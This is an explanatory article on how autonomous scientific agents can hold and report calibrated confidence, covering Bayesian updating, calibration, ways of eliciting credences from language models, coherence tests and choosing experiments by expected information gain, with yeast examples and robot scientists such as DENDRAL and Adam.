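# Calibrated confidence and scepticism in autonomous scientific agents

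## What is a scientific agent that knows how sure it is?

An autonomous scientific agent is a computer system that proposes hypotheses, runs experiments and draws conclusions with little human direction. Most recent agents consist of a large language model (the base model) and the code and prompts that give it tools, memory and a working procedure (the scaffold). An agent that is right 70% of the time is much more useful to a laboratory if it can distinguish its solid findings from its guesses than if it presents them all with the same confidence.

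*Empowering Biomedical Discovery with AI Agents* (2024) proposed early on that agents should assess how uncertain their hypotheses are and use that uncertainty to guide the search for further knowledge, in a way that human scientists can trust. This requires some probability theory and a clear idea of where probabilities enter the research process.

### The research loop

Research is a loop in which a scientist starts from a hypothesis, chooses an experiment to test it, collects evidence, revises the belief, and uses the revised belief to choose the next experiment. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) grades AI systems by how much of this loop they run. A Level 2 agent carries out a stage that a human has set up, such as a series of experiments on a given hypothesis. A Level 3 agent runs the whole loop and can change the hypotheses as it goes.

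A group at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden has built a system that comes close to carrying out the whole cycle on living cells. Wik (2026), in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, describes a laboratory for brewer's yeast that identifies questions, recommends experiments, evaluates the outcomes and uses them to refine its understanding. *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn*, in The Brighter Side of News, gives the details. The researchers assembled about 60,000 structured relationships about yeast and searched them for patterns with a program that induces logical rules. Combining those rules with measurements of the cells' metabolism gave 1,933 candidate hypotheses. The researchers selected some involving five amino acids, a language model helped design the interventions, and robots moved the liquids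 and grew the cells. One finding was that a compound called aminoadipate partly protects yeast from formic acid. People still did some of the physical work and set the boundaries of the research.

Most agents built on language models have no such laboratory. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2025) observe in *Autonomous Agents for Scientific Discovery* that these agents work mainly in computation and simulation. In psychology, agents can get around the shortage of robots by using online behavioural experiments, which are fast and cheap. *auto-psych* (2026) describes an agent-driven loop that can draw on such experiments.

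An agent can carry out research steps without using the results to choose the next one. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems and found nine that feed results back into the next step. Seven of the nine used an internal signal, such as a benchmark score or an automated reviewer's verdict. An eighth lacked evidence that its loop worked as claimed. Only CAMEO, a materials platform older than the language-model agents, used physical measurements to choose the next experiment. The sample leans heavily towards computational research, so it provides little evidence about wet laboratories like the Swedish one. The autonomy labels are also rough, since a second coder working from abstracts agreed with only half of them.

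An agent can skip a step of the loop. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) reports runs in which an agent that worked by planning spent 83% of its loop steps on tests and none on updating its beliefs. It could still go from hypothesis to test and back, but a reader would struggle to trace which evidence each judgement was based on.

### From DENDRAL to language models

DENDRAL, the first AI program for a problem of scientific reasoning, was much easier to follow. A group at Stanford began it in 1965 to work out the structure of organic molecules from mass spectrometry data. A mass spectrometer breaks a molecule into charged fragments and sorts them by mass, and the chemist must work out which arrangement of atoms would have produced those fragments. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg came to the problem through NASA's Mars missions, for which he had designed a spectrometer to look for signs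 of life, according to the US National Library of Medicine's *Computers, Artificial Intelligence, and Expert Systems in Biomedical Research*.

Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993), in *DENDRAL*, call the method plan, generate and test. A planning program derived constraints from the spectrum. A generator then listed every arrangement of atoms that the constraints allowed, each exactly once, using an algorithm that its designers had proved complete. Finally, a testing program predicted each candidate's spectrum and compared it with the real one. In one worked session with a later version, a chemist supplied the formula C₁₂H₁₄O and nine further facts or assumptions (for example, that there was a keto group in a five-membered ring and that there were no methyl groups), and the program returned 47 structures. If a structure with that formula is not among the 47, a reader can find the constraint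 that excluded it. The project also kept a trace of the reasoning steps and a log of everything the chemist typed, including mistakes.

Encoding the chemistry took thousands of hours, and after more than a decade the program could still handle only certain groups of compounds. Later robot scientists also kept complete records. Adam, a machine for yeast genetics, could produce a full record of each investigation as a by-product of running it, according to *On the formalization and reuse of scientific research*.

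An agent built on a language model is more flexible than DENDRAL but harder to inspect. It can read papers in almost any field, write its own analysis code and propose explanations that nobody entered in advance. But its knowledge is stored in billions of numerical weights, with no list of constraints to check, and the reasoning it writes out may differ from the process that produced its answer. It also samples hypotheses instead of enumerating them as DENDRAL did, so if the right one is missing, no rule explains the omission. Developers could make up for some of this with better records, but most do not provide them. Of the 24 systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 20 came with released code but only nine with the random seeds or execution traces that a reviewer would need to reproduce a run. The Chalmers group combined the two approaches, using explicit logical rules to search for patterns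 and bringing in the language model afterwards.

### Credence, and how evidence moves it

Where nobody can read off the reasons for a conclusion, the agent's stated confidence matters all the more. An agent's *credence* in a claim is the probability it assigns to the claim being true. The credence before a given piece of evidence is the *prior*, and the credence after it is the *posterior*. The arithmetic that connects them, Bayes' rule, is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

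posterior odds = prior odds × P(result if the claim is true) / P(result if the claim is false)

Suppose an agent starts with a credence of 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4, that some compound protects yeast from an acid (the numbers here are invented). It runs a growth test and gets a positive result, which is eight times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. The odds become 8 to 4, or 2 to 1, and the credence rises to about 0.67.

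Counting cases gives the same answer. If 20 of 100 such claims are true, a test that comes out positive for 80% of true claims and 10% of false ones flags 16 true claims and 8 false ones. The credence after a positive result is therefore 16/24, or about 0.67. Only 4 of the 76 claims with a negative result are true, so a negative result would have lowered the credence to about 0.05. The average of the two possible posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, is 0.24 × 0.67 + 0.76 × 0.05 ≈ 0.2, the same as the prior. An agent that expects a test to make it more confident on average has made a mistake, because it should already have raised its credence.

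The probability of the result if the claim is false is hard to estimate, because the agent has to think of what else could have made the yeast grow, such as a weak batch of acid. These other explanations also matter when the experiment is repeated. A second positive result with a likelihood ratio of eight would raise the odds to 16 to 1, a credence of 0.94, but only if its errors are independent of the first result's. If both runs used the same weak acid, the second adds very little evidence.

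### Calibration and discrimination

An agent has good *calibration* if its stated confidences match how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the claims it gives 70% confidence should be true. Checking this takes a large batch of claims, because a single claim turns out either true or false, which can hardly show whether a credence of 0.67 was right.

When the agent estimates a quantity, it states an interval. For example, it might report with 95% confidence that a compound melts between 181 and 187 °C. If it does the same for many other compounds, 95% of the intervals should contain the true value. The share that do is called the *coverage*. If coverage is only 75%, the intervals are too narrow. The width of the intervals also matters, because an agent could reach exactly 95% coverage by giving absurdly wide intervals nineteen times out of twenty and an absurdly narrow one the twentieth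 time.

Calibration for claims has a similar loophole. Suppose 200 of 1,000 hypotheses are true, and a forecaster who knows only that overall rate gives each one a 20% chance of being true. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, because exactly 20% of those claims are true, but they don't help anyone decide which hypothesis to test. The forecaster lacks *discrimination*, the ability to rank true claims above false ones.

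A forecaster can also rank claims perfectly but be badly calibrated. One who gives 90% to every true claim and 80% to every false one does this, because none of the claims at 80% are true. This is easier to fix than a missing ranking, since anyone with a record of past results can replace the 90s and 80s with the frequencies that actually occurred. If every claim gets 20%, no relabelling can produce a ranking. Whether ranking or calibration matters more depends on the decision. A laboratory with 1,933 candidate hypotheses and money to test fifty needs a ranking, but to decide whether one finding is solid enough to build on, it needs a calibrated probability. Proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score, reward both.

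### Ignorance and noise

More data can reduce some kinds of uncertainty but not others. Suppose yeast growth varies by about 10% from one well of a laboratory plate to the next. The standard error of the average over *n* wells is 10%/√*n*, so it is about 5% with four wells and 1% with a hundred. The next well will still typically differ from the average by about 10%. Statisticians call the reducible uncertainty about the average *epistemic* and the irreducible scatter between wells *aleatoric*.

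A credence alone doesn't show whether more evidence would change it. An agent may give 0.5 to the claim that a compound is toxic to yeast and 0.5 to the claim that a fair coin will land heads. A few experiments will move the first number towards 0 or 1, but no number of tosses will change the second. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, describe game-playing programs that are rewarded for taking actions whose consequences they predict badly, a method that works for many computer games. In a laboratory, the same rule could make an agent keep using its noisiest instrument indefinitely, because random noise stays unpredictable however much data the agent collects.

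The line between the two can move. If sequencing showed that the fast-growing wells contained a mutant, part of the scatter would no longer count as noise. Some errors are reducible in principle but not by repetition. If a thermometer reads ten degrees high, only using a different thermometer will help, because a hundred readings from the first will agree closely on the wrong melting point and the interval will shrink around it.

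### Scepticism as a demand for tests

Scepticism here means withholding belief from a claim until it has passed tests that it would probably have failed if false. The last condition matters most. In the yeast example, a false claim had a 10% chance of passing, and passing raised the credence from 0.2 to 0.67. If false claims passed 70% of the time and true ones 80%, passing would raise the credence from 0.2 to only 0.22. An agent can run many such tests and still gain little evidence for a claim, particularly if the tests share the same flaws.

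Low confidence is something else. An agent that halves all its credences to be on the safe side will give 33% to claims that are true 67% of the time, which is a calibration error like any other, and it has tested nothing. Refusing to conclude is different again. An agent that answers every question with a call for more research will never be caught in an error, but it will never finish anything either. A sceptical agent names the test, says beforehand which result would count against the claim, and accepts the claim if it survives, at whatever credence the evidence supports. (When it may keep testing until it likes the answer, it needs stricter accounting, which is the business of sequential testing.)

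A language model's review of its own work can be a poor substitute for a test. Ding and colleagues cite the developers of ChemCrow, a 2023 chemistry agent, who reported that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones when it evaluated its own work. Models have improved greatly since then, but if any reviewer approves flawed work almost as often as sound work, its approval should barely change an agent's confidence in a result.

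### Claims that no checker can settle

Calibrated confidence matters less in mathematics, where programs called proof assistants, such as Lean, can check every step of a formal proof and accept or reject it. Once the program accepts a proof, people only need to check that the formal statement expresses what the mathematician meant, regardless of how confident the agent was. Lotz and Wenzel (2026) similarly conclude in *Research with AI Agents* that agents are most efficient when people delegate tasks whose results they can check against a criterion fixed in advance.

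No program can check in that way whether a drug lowers blood pressure. The evidence comes from particular patients on a particular dose, and the next trial may give a different result. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) contrast mathematics and program search, where checking a candidate costs almost nothing, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. They call the loop from hypothesis to revised hypothesis "still often anecdotal".

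Physical experiments do not remove the difficulty, because somebody has to interpret the readings. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory for new materials, reported making dozens of inorganic compounds in 2023, but later scrutiny of how it had identified them raised doubts about what its "success" meant. Any statement of what the robots had made was still an empirical claim, which needs a credence and some account of the tests it has passed.

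## How can an agent write down what it believes?

An agent that has finished a growth test on yeast could record its belief as a probability that a sentence is true, a range for a measurement, a set of weights on rival models or a short list of possible answers. Each contains a number such as 0.9 or 95%, but the number means something different in each. An agent with a credence of 0.95 that a compound protects yeast, for instance, could still hold almost any belief about how fast the yeast will grow.

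### Four forms of belief

A credence is the most flexible form, because an agent can attach one to any sentence it can write, but the sentence may be vague. An agent might give a credence of 0.67 to "aminoadipate protects yeast from formic acid". If aminoadipate then raises growth by 1%, or helps only in dilute acid, two biologists might disagree about whether the claim was true, and nobody could score the credence. The agent can avoid this by writing down in advance which result would settle the claim.

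An agent can check a predicted range by taking a measurement, but it has to specify which quantity the range describes. In the earlier example of 100 yeast wells, the 95% range is about ±2% for the true average but about ±20% for the next well. An agent that used the narrow range for the next well would be wrong about five times out of six.

An agent can also keep a list of explicit models and give each a weight. Suppose that in one model the compound neutralises the acid, which gives the yeast a 90% chance of growing in tomorrow's test. In another, the compound feeds the yeast, and the chance is 30%. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the overall prediction is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66. If the yeast grows, the weight of the first model rises to 0.54/0.66, or about 0.82. A reader can see what the agent expects under each explanation, which a single credence would not show. The Model Discovery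 Agent keeps its beliefs in this form. However, the weights only compare the models on the list, and they add up to 1 even if every model is wrong.

*Conformal prediction* produces a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. It works with any predictor, even a badly calibrated one. The agent first sets aside, say, 100 cases with known answers that the predictor has not trained on. For each case it computes an error score, for example 1 minus the probability that the predictor gave to the right answer. The 91st smallest score becomes the cut-off. For a new case, the set includes every answer whose score is no higher than the cut-off. If the new case resembles the old ones, the score of its right answer is equally likely to land in any of the 101 places in the ranking. The set therefore has at least a 91/101 chance of containing the right answer, or just over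 90%. The same guarantee holds for a poor predictor, but its sets are larger.

"Resembles" here means that the cases are *exchangeable*, meaning their joint probability is the same whatever order they come in. Random draws from one fixed population are exchangeable. An agent that chooses its own experiments can easily violate this condition, for example by setting its cut-off on well-studied compounds and then moving to an unfamiliar family where it expects to learn more. The guarantee is also an average, so 90% overall could mean 99% on easy cases and 50% on hard ones.

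*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) tested the method on two small OpenAI models, using simulated scenarios whose correct probabilities were known exactly. The 90% sets contained the correct probabilities in 94 of 100 new scenarios for one model and 90 of 100 for the other. The new scenarios came from the same design as the old ones, so this result doesn't show how well the sets would work on a different subject.

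### Getting a credence out of a language model

The simplest way to find out how confident a language model is in an answer is to ask it, in a follow-up prompt, for the probability that the answer is correct. This works with any model, including those that companies serve only through an interface, and the model can reason about the evidence before it gives a number. But the numbers tend to be coarse, which makes them hard to use for ranking many hypotheses. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) put 960 questions about pairs of sentences and medical abstracts to Qwen3.8-27B, a model with public weights, with its reasoning mode switched off. 70% of the probabilities it gave were either 0.95 or 0.05.

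Token probabilities are much finer. Before a model writes each token (a word or a piece of one), it computes a probability for every token it could write next. A researcher can ask the model whether a claim is true and divide the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". This measures how likely the model is to write a word, so the phrasing matters. In Dixon's example of a patient, "urgent review" gets 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15 under one prompt, and 0.20 and 0.40 under another. The more likely phrase changes, but the two phrases mean the same thing and their probabilities add up to 0.60 under both prompts.

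Adding up the probabilities of phrases with the same meaning helped in Dixon's main comparison, on 200 records of financial market commentary. The summed probabilities matched the reference answer 88.5% of the time, compared with 81.5% for probabilities that the same model wrote in its output. Raw token probabilities were still a poor guide to uncertainty. In the simulated scenarios, their spread did not correlate with the spread of the correct probabilities. The correlation rose to 0.74 after Dixon fitted a correction on cases with known answers. When the prompt was paraphrased, the estimate stayed within a preset margin in 94% and 100% of cases for the two models, but this fell to 71% and 81% when the evidence came before the definitions.

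A researcher can also ask the same question many times, with some randomness in the model's output, and see how often the answers agree. Suppose an agent asks ten times why the yeast survived. Seven answers, in various wordings, say that the compound neutralised the acid, two that it fed the cells, and one that the acid was weak. A second model can group the answers by checking whether each implies the other, as *HalluScan* (2026) describes. The groups' shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. *Semantic entropy* is the entropy of those shares:

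H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and about 2.30 if all ten differed. It measures uncertainty about the whole question, while the largest share, 0.7, can serve as a credence in the most common answer. AutoDiscovery, a system that searches for surprising findings, also gets its beliefs by sampling.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, designed semantic entropy to catch confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. If a model has learned a falsehood and repeats it every time, the entropy is zero. *Semantic Energy* (2025) proposed a different score for cases where semantic entropy indicates confidence, and in those cases it separated right answers from wrong ones over 13% better. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025),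 in *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*, also describe the grouping of answers as unstable when answers vary in length.

Long texts make the problem worse. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) compared the first fabricated claim in a run with the fabrications directly after it. The later fabrications were nearly four times as numerous, yet their semantic entropy was 28–34% lower. The four Qwen3 models tested were small, with at most 8 billion parameters. But a research agent also reads its own earlier conclusions, and a false one could make another false one seem like a natural continuation to the agent.

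*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) compared three ways of measuring confidence, using a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model and 1,500 factual questions. It measured discrimination, the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen right answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Sampling 16 answers and taking the share that agreed did best, scoring 0.825. Asking the model for a number scored 0.559 and reading token probabilities scored 0.596, because both gave near-certainty to almost everything. Sampling was not well calibrated either, with a typical gap of 25 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. It also assumes that a model's answers vary in proportion to its uncertainty, which would not hold for a forecaster who thinks rain is 60% likely and therefore predicts "rain" every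 time.

Researchers with access to a model's internals can train a *probe*. They run the model on questions with known answers and record its activations, the numbers its internal units produce. They then fit a small classifier that predicts from these numbers whether the model's answer is right. On a new question, the probe uses the activations to estimate the probability that the answer is right, with little extra computation. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes probes that estimate semantic entropy without repeated sampling. It also describes earlier signs that models encode whether a question is answerable even when they then make up an answer. A probe may therefore pick up information that the written answer leaves out.

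A probe measures whatever separated right answers from wrong ones in its training questions. If most of the easy questions were about chemistry and most of the hard ones about genetics, it may have learned to recognise the topic. A probe trained to predict semantic entropy will also, like semantic entropy itself, miss errors that the model makes consistently.

### How firm is the belief?

A credence of 0.5 can come from a hundred experiments or from none. Suppose an agent wants to estimate the share of yeast strains in which a compound works, and so how likely it is to work in the next strain. Statisticians often describe belief about such a share with a Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution, whose mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Each success adds 1 to *a* and each failure adds 1 to *b*. Beta(1,1) and Beta(50,50) both have a mean of 0.5, but the first treats every share from 0 to 1 as equally likely, while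 the second concentrates around one half.

Beta(1,1) and Beta(50,50) both have a mean of 0.5, so both give the next strain a 50% chance. But after one success, the first becomes Beta(2,1), with a mean of about 0.67, and the second becomes Beta(51,50), with a mean of about 0.505. After ten successes in a row, the means would be about 0.92 and 0.55.

An agent that has stored only "0.5" can't work out which of these updates is right, or whether testing one more strain is worth the money. It also needs to keep *a* and *b*, or the experiments behind them. A hypothesis registry can store both.

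Sampling a language model does not supply the missing information. A thousand samples show precisely how often the model gives each answer, but they add no test results from other strains of yeast. If the agent counted the samples as experimental successes and failures, it could make its credence as resistant to new evidence as it liked without running an experiment. A more direct check is to show the model a new result and see how far its credence moves.

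### Do the credences fit together?

Some mistakes in an agent's credences can be found without an experiment. The credences in a claim and its negation must add up to 1, and a conjunction can't be more likely than either of its parts. Suppose an agent is 70% sure that a compound protects yeast but, when asked separately, 60% sure that it doesn't. Li and colleagues point out that acting on such numbers can lead to a guaranteed loss. The agent would pay 70p for a ticket that pays £1 if the compound protects yeast, and 60p for one that pays £1 if it doesn't, so it would spend £1.30 to receive £1. In a laboratory, the agent might follow up a hypothesis or drop it depending on whether the question contained the word "not".

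The usual way of querying a language model doesn't prevent inconsistent answers. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) points out that separate calls to a model create separate contexts, so the axioms of probability alone don't require the answers to agree.

GPT-5's probabilities for two opposing outcomes added up to almost exactly 1 when it could see some of its earlier answers. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) asked the model for 78 probabilities about the 2020 US election in each of 553 sessions. The sum of its probabilities for Trump and Biden winning the same state differed from 1 by 0.00004 on average, compared with 0.248 for people. The model could always see its seven latest answers, so it may sometimes have calculated one candidate's probability by subtracting the other's from 100%. In 18.8% of its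 judgments about conjunctions, it still gave the conjunction a higher probability than one of its parts, compared with 58.5% for people.

When Li and colleagues asked each question in a separate call, they found much larger gaps. For Qwen3.8-27B, the sum of the probabilities for a statement and its negation differed from 1 by an average of 0.293 when read from the tokens and 0.122 when the model wrote them out. The token readout favoured "no" for both in 196 of 480 pairs, whereas the written numbers tended towards "yes" for both. Since the model and questions were the same, part of the incoherence must come from how the probabilities were obtained. For Jev, a commercial model built to return probabilities instead of text, the sum differed from 1 by only 0.064. But when the researchers asked it separately about three labels of which exactly one applied, its probabilities added up to 1.14 on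 average.

In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked 16 models for the chances of success and of failure in 60 everyday, business, health and other scenarios. On average, the two chances added up to between 7.7 percentage points below 100% and 16.6 above it, depending on the model, and 14 of the models were above. Cho and Koshiyama describe the excess as optimism, but their measure treats success and failure alike, so on its own it can't distinguish optimism from a habit of overrating whatever outcome the question mentions. When a scenario stated the relevant rate, every model reported that rate and the discrepancy disappeared.

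The five fully tested models did better on conjunctions, with violations in 0–10% of cases. Some of these successes may be due to familiarity with the test. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) gave Jev a well-known task from psychology, which asks whether a person is more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have that occupation and belong to an activist group. Jev was right in all 500 responses but wrong in all 500 on an edited version with the same logic, which suggests that it recognised the famous puzzle rather than understood the rule.

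A model can also pass a coherence test when its confidences are uninformative. Matta and colleagues used two-step questions, where anyone who answers the whole question correctly must also have the second step right, so confidence in the whole should never exceed confidence in the second step. It did 31% of the time when confidence was measured by sampling, and only 4.9% of the time when the model wrote its confidence as a number, but the written numbers were almost all close to 1 and so could barely differ. An agent that gave 1/3 to each of three exclusive hypotheses, whatever the evidence, would also be coherent, but its confidences wouldn't help a scientist choose between them.

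The best recent models do well on a harder test. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) checked seven recent models against the law of total probability, the rule that gave 0.66 for the two yeast models. In one type of problem, the model saw a source's report and its track record. Separate calls then asked how likely the reported claim was, how likely the source was to be careful, and how likely the claim would be if the source were careful or careless. The first answer should equal the average of the last two, weighted by how likely the source was to be careful or careless. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 missed by 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, did worst. All seven were nearly exact when the problem stated every probability, and most of the error came from problems with verbal descriptions such as "usually" or chains of linked claims.

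Potash also repeated some questions in three wordings to separate noise from stable contradictions. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had equally large discrepancies on average. GLM's mostly changed with the wording, so averaging several answers would reduce them, but Gemini's persisted. In every model, larger discrepancies were associated with larger errors against the exact answer, with rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62. This association is partly guaranteed, because if two numbers that should be equal differ, at least one of them is wrong. For the same reason, a scientific agent can use the check to detect errors before anybody knows the answer.

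Checking claims two at a time can miss an inconsistency. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its own pairwise test. Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of three hypotheses and holds that no two can be true together. Any two of these probabilities are consistent, but all three add up to 1.5, and the total can't exceed 1.

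### Is a stated confidence only text?

Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026) object in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* that when a language model reports its confidence, "the answer is more text". They argue that the model has learned how people express confidence, not how often they are right. The three are affiliated with the company Duo Dimensio and advocate models trained directly on quantitative records instead.

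They are right about where the number comes from, but that doesn't determine whether it is any good. A weather forecaster's "70%" is also just words, and people rely on it because it rains on about 70% of the days that get that forecast. A model's number should likewise predict how often the model is right. It should also rise or fall by a suitable amount when the evidence changes, and stay the same when only the wording changes. These last two requirements matter because calibration alone is too easy to achieve, as the forecaster who gave every hypothesis 20% showed.

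By this standard, the objection is true of some models and false of others. In Potash's test, where models wrote all their probabilities as text, those of GPT-6.1 Sol were off by 0.34 in log-odds on average, or about 8 percentage points for an answer near 50%. Matta and colleagues tested a Qwen model whose written confidences were barely better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones. Even models that rarely get a conjunction wrong can respond poorly to evidence. When Cho and Koshiyama varied the evidence for an outcome step by step, the probabilities from their five models broke the expected order in 27–47% of cases.

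The objection also applies to token probabilities, since these are probabilities of words. They can still respond well to evidence after correction. When Dixon replaced one piece of evidence with a contradictory one, the corrected estimates moved in the right direction in 96% of repeats for one model and 100% for the other.

Vandeventer and colleagues accept that such corrections are possible, but object that they come from outside the model. A thermometer's corrections also come from outside, since someone has to check it against known temperatures. A more serious problem is that a correction fitted on one kind of question may fail on another. An agent that moves from yeast to human cells needs a new set of settled claims before anyone can trust its 90% confidence.

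## How does an agent pick the experiment that would teach it most?

A laboratory can rarely run every experiment that bears on a question. An agent with explicit credences can use them to choose among experiments. It calculates how much each available experiment would reduce its uncertainty on average, and runs the one with the largest reduction. *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (Lindley, 1956) proposed a measure of this kind for experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world rather than reach a decision. Statisticians now call this measure *expected information gain*.

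### Expected information gain

The measure is built on entropy, the same quantity that semantic entropy applies to groups of answers, but here with logarithms to base 2, so that it comes in bits. H(h) stands for the entropy of an agent's credences p(h) in a set of rival hypotheses. For two equally likely hypotheses it is 1 bit. After a result *y*, the agent has new credences p(h|y) and a new entropy H(h|y). It doesn't know beforehand which result it will get, so it averages over the possible results, weighting each by how likely it is:

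expected gain = H(h) − Σ p(y) H(h|y)

Writing out both entropies as averages over hypotheses and results together turns this into

expected gain = Σ p(h,y) log₂ [p(h|y) / p(h)]

By the definition of conditional probability, p(h|y) is p(h,y)/p(y), so the fraction in the brackets equals p(h,y) / [p(h) p(y)]. The sum is then the standard formula for the *mutual information* between hypothesis and result, which measures how much knowing either one helps to predict the other. The formula treats *h* and *y* alike, so the two can swap places:

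expected gain = H(y) − Σ p(h) H(y|h)

This second version is often easier to use. The agent takes its uncertainty about the result and subtracts the uncertainty it would still have if it knew which hypothesis was true.

Suppose an agent gives a credence of 0.5 to each of two explanations for the surviving yeast, that the compound neutralises the acid or that it feeds the cells. (The numbers are invented.) Test A measures the acidity of the medium. It comes out positive with probability 0.9 if the compound neutralises the acid and 0.1 if it feeds the cells. A positive result would raise the first credence to 0.9 and a negative one would lower it to 0.1. Either result would reduce the entropy of the agent's credences from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so the expected information gain is 0.53 bits.

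Test B records whether the number of yeast colonies on a plate is odd or even, and both explanations give even odds. The result has an entropy of 1 bit, the same as Test A's. But knowing the right explanation would not reduce this uncertainty, so the expected gain is 1 − 1 = 0. An agent that only looked for unpredictable results would rate the two tests equally.

The expected gain is never negative, but a single result can leave the agent less sure than before. If Test A has come out positive once, a second run gains 0.21 bits on average. If the second run comes out negative, though, the agent is back at 0.5 and its entropy has gone up from 0.47 bits to 1. The second run is also worth less than half as much as the first, so a different test may now be the better choice. (The expected gain also equals the average Bayesian surprise of the result, which some agents use as a reward.)

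### Doubt about the instrument

Suppose the acidity meter behind Test A gives a random reading with probability 0.2. If the compound neutralises the acid, the chance of a positive reading falls from 0.9 to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. If it feeds the cells, the chance rises from 0.1 to 0.18. The expected gain therefore falls from 0.53 bits to 0.32. An agent that ignored the meter's faults would prefer Test A to a cruder test that is positive 85% of the time under one explanation and 15% under the other. But the cruder test has an expected gain of 0.39 bits, so it is the better choice if its own instrument is reliable.

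The agent's next step should depend on where the random readings come from. Each reading might have a separate 20% chance of being random, or there might be a 20% chance that the meter is broken and every reading is random. The agent gains 0.32 bits from a single reading in either case. From two readings it gains 0.52 bits if the errors are independent, but only 0.46 if the meter may be broken, because a broken meter makes both readings random. If the meter may be broken, even unlimited readings would give the agent no more than 0.8 bits on average.

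The agent could first check the meter with a sample whose acidity it already knows. The check alone gives no information about the yeast, so a rule that looks only one experiment ahead, and counts only information about the yeast, would never choose it. The agent has to compare pairs of steps. Suppose the check is conclusive and uses the same resources as one reading, and the laboratory has a working replacement meter. A check followed by a reading then gives 0.53 bits, compared with 0.46 for two readings from the unchecked meter, so the agent should check first. Two readings would be better if the chance of a broken meter were below about 14%. They would also be better at 20% if the laboratory had no replacement, because a check followed by a reading would then give only 0.8 × 0.53 = 0.42 bits.

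### Adam and the price of an experiment

Experiments also differ in price. The group that built Adam, the robot scientist for yeast genetics, considered price from the start when choosing experiments. In *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist*, King, Whelan and colleagues (2004) tested this approach on a forerunner of Adam that still needed a technician for some steps.

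The forerunner had to work out which enzymes certain yeast genes code for. Yeast makes some of its amino acids in a chain of chemical steps, each with its own enzyme. A mutant that lacks one of the genes can't complete the chain, so it stops growing unless the medium supplies a substance from after the missing step. The machine could narrow down which step was missing by adding different substances and seeing which restored growth.

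Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments* describes a test with eight genes and nine substances. The robot could add one or two substances at a time, which made 360 possible experiments. Running them all would have taken more than 180 days, and the most expensive substance cost over 900 times as much as the cheapest.

Ideally, the program would find the sequence of experiments that reaches a single hypothesis at the lowest expected cost. That would mean considering every possible sequence, which takes too long to compute. Bryant, Muggleton and colleagues, in *Combining Inductive Logic Programming, Active Learning and Robotics*, used an approximation that looks one experiment ahead:

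expected cost ≈ price of this experiment + average price of the others × number still needed afterwards

The program can use entropy to estimate how many more experiments it needs. Sverchkov and Craven (2017) explain in *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design* that the results of a series of yes-or-no experiments work like the digits of a binary code that identifies the right hypothesis. If 2 bits of uncertainty remain after an experiment, the program will probably need about two more.

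Suppose there are four equally likely hypotheses and other experiments cost £20 on average. One experiment costs £1, but all four hypotheses predict that the yeast will grow, so the result would not help distinguish them. It would leave 2 bits of uncertainty, and the expected total cost would be 1 + 20 × 2 = £41. Another experiment costs £15 and splits the hypotheses two against two. It would leave 1 bit, and the expected total would be 15 + 20 × 1 = £35. The program would choose the £15 experiment, while a laboratory that always ran the cheapest one would choose the £1 experiment.

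King, Whelan and colleagues report that in the real experiments, this rule cut the cost threefold compared with always choosing the cheapest experiment, and a hundredfold compared with choosing at random. They also gave the task to nine graduate computer scientists and biologists. Craven (2009), in *Refining Metabolic Network Models in the Robot Scientist Project*, quotes their finding that the robot and the best human did not differ significantly in the number of rounds needed to reach a given accuracy.

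The test was easier than most research because the group already had a correct model of the pathway. Even so, the published solution still lists more than one enzyme for five of the eight genes, because the substances that could have separated the remaining hypotheses were not available. If two hypotheses predict the same result for every experiment the laboratory can run, the expected gain from trying to tell them apart is zero, whichever rule the agent uses to select experiments.

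The first robot's growth readings also had about 25% noise, mostly because of contamination, according to *The Robot Scientist Project* (King, Young and colleagues, 2005). The expected-cost formula has no term for a wrong reading. If a quarter of the readings were wrong, a reading that should have settled the choice between two equally likely hypotheses would have provided only 0.19 bits of information instead of 1. Controls and repeats can make up for this, but the formula also leaves out what they cost.

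The group commissioned Adam itself at the end of 2005. Adam repeated the experiments without the manual steps and did slightly better, according to the *Supporting Online Material* for the group's 2009 paper.

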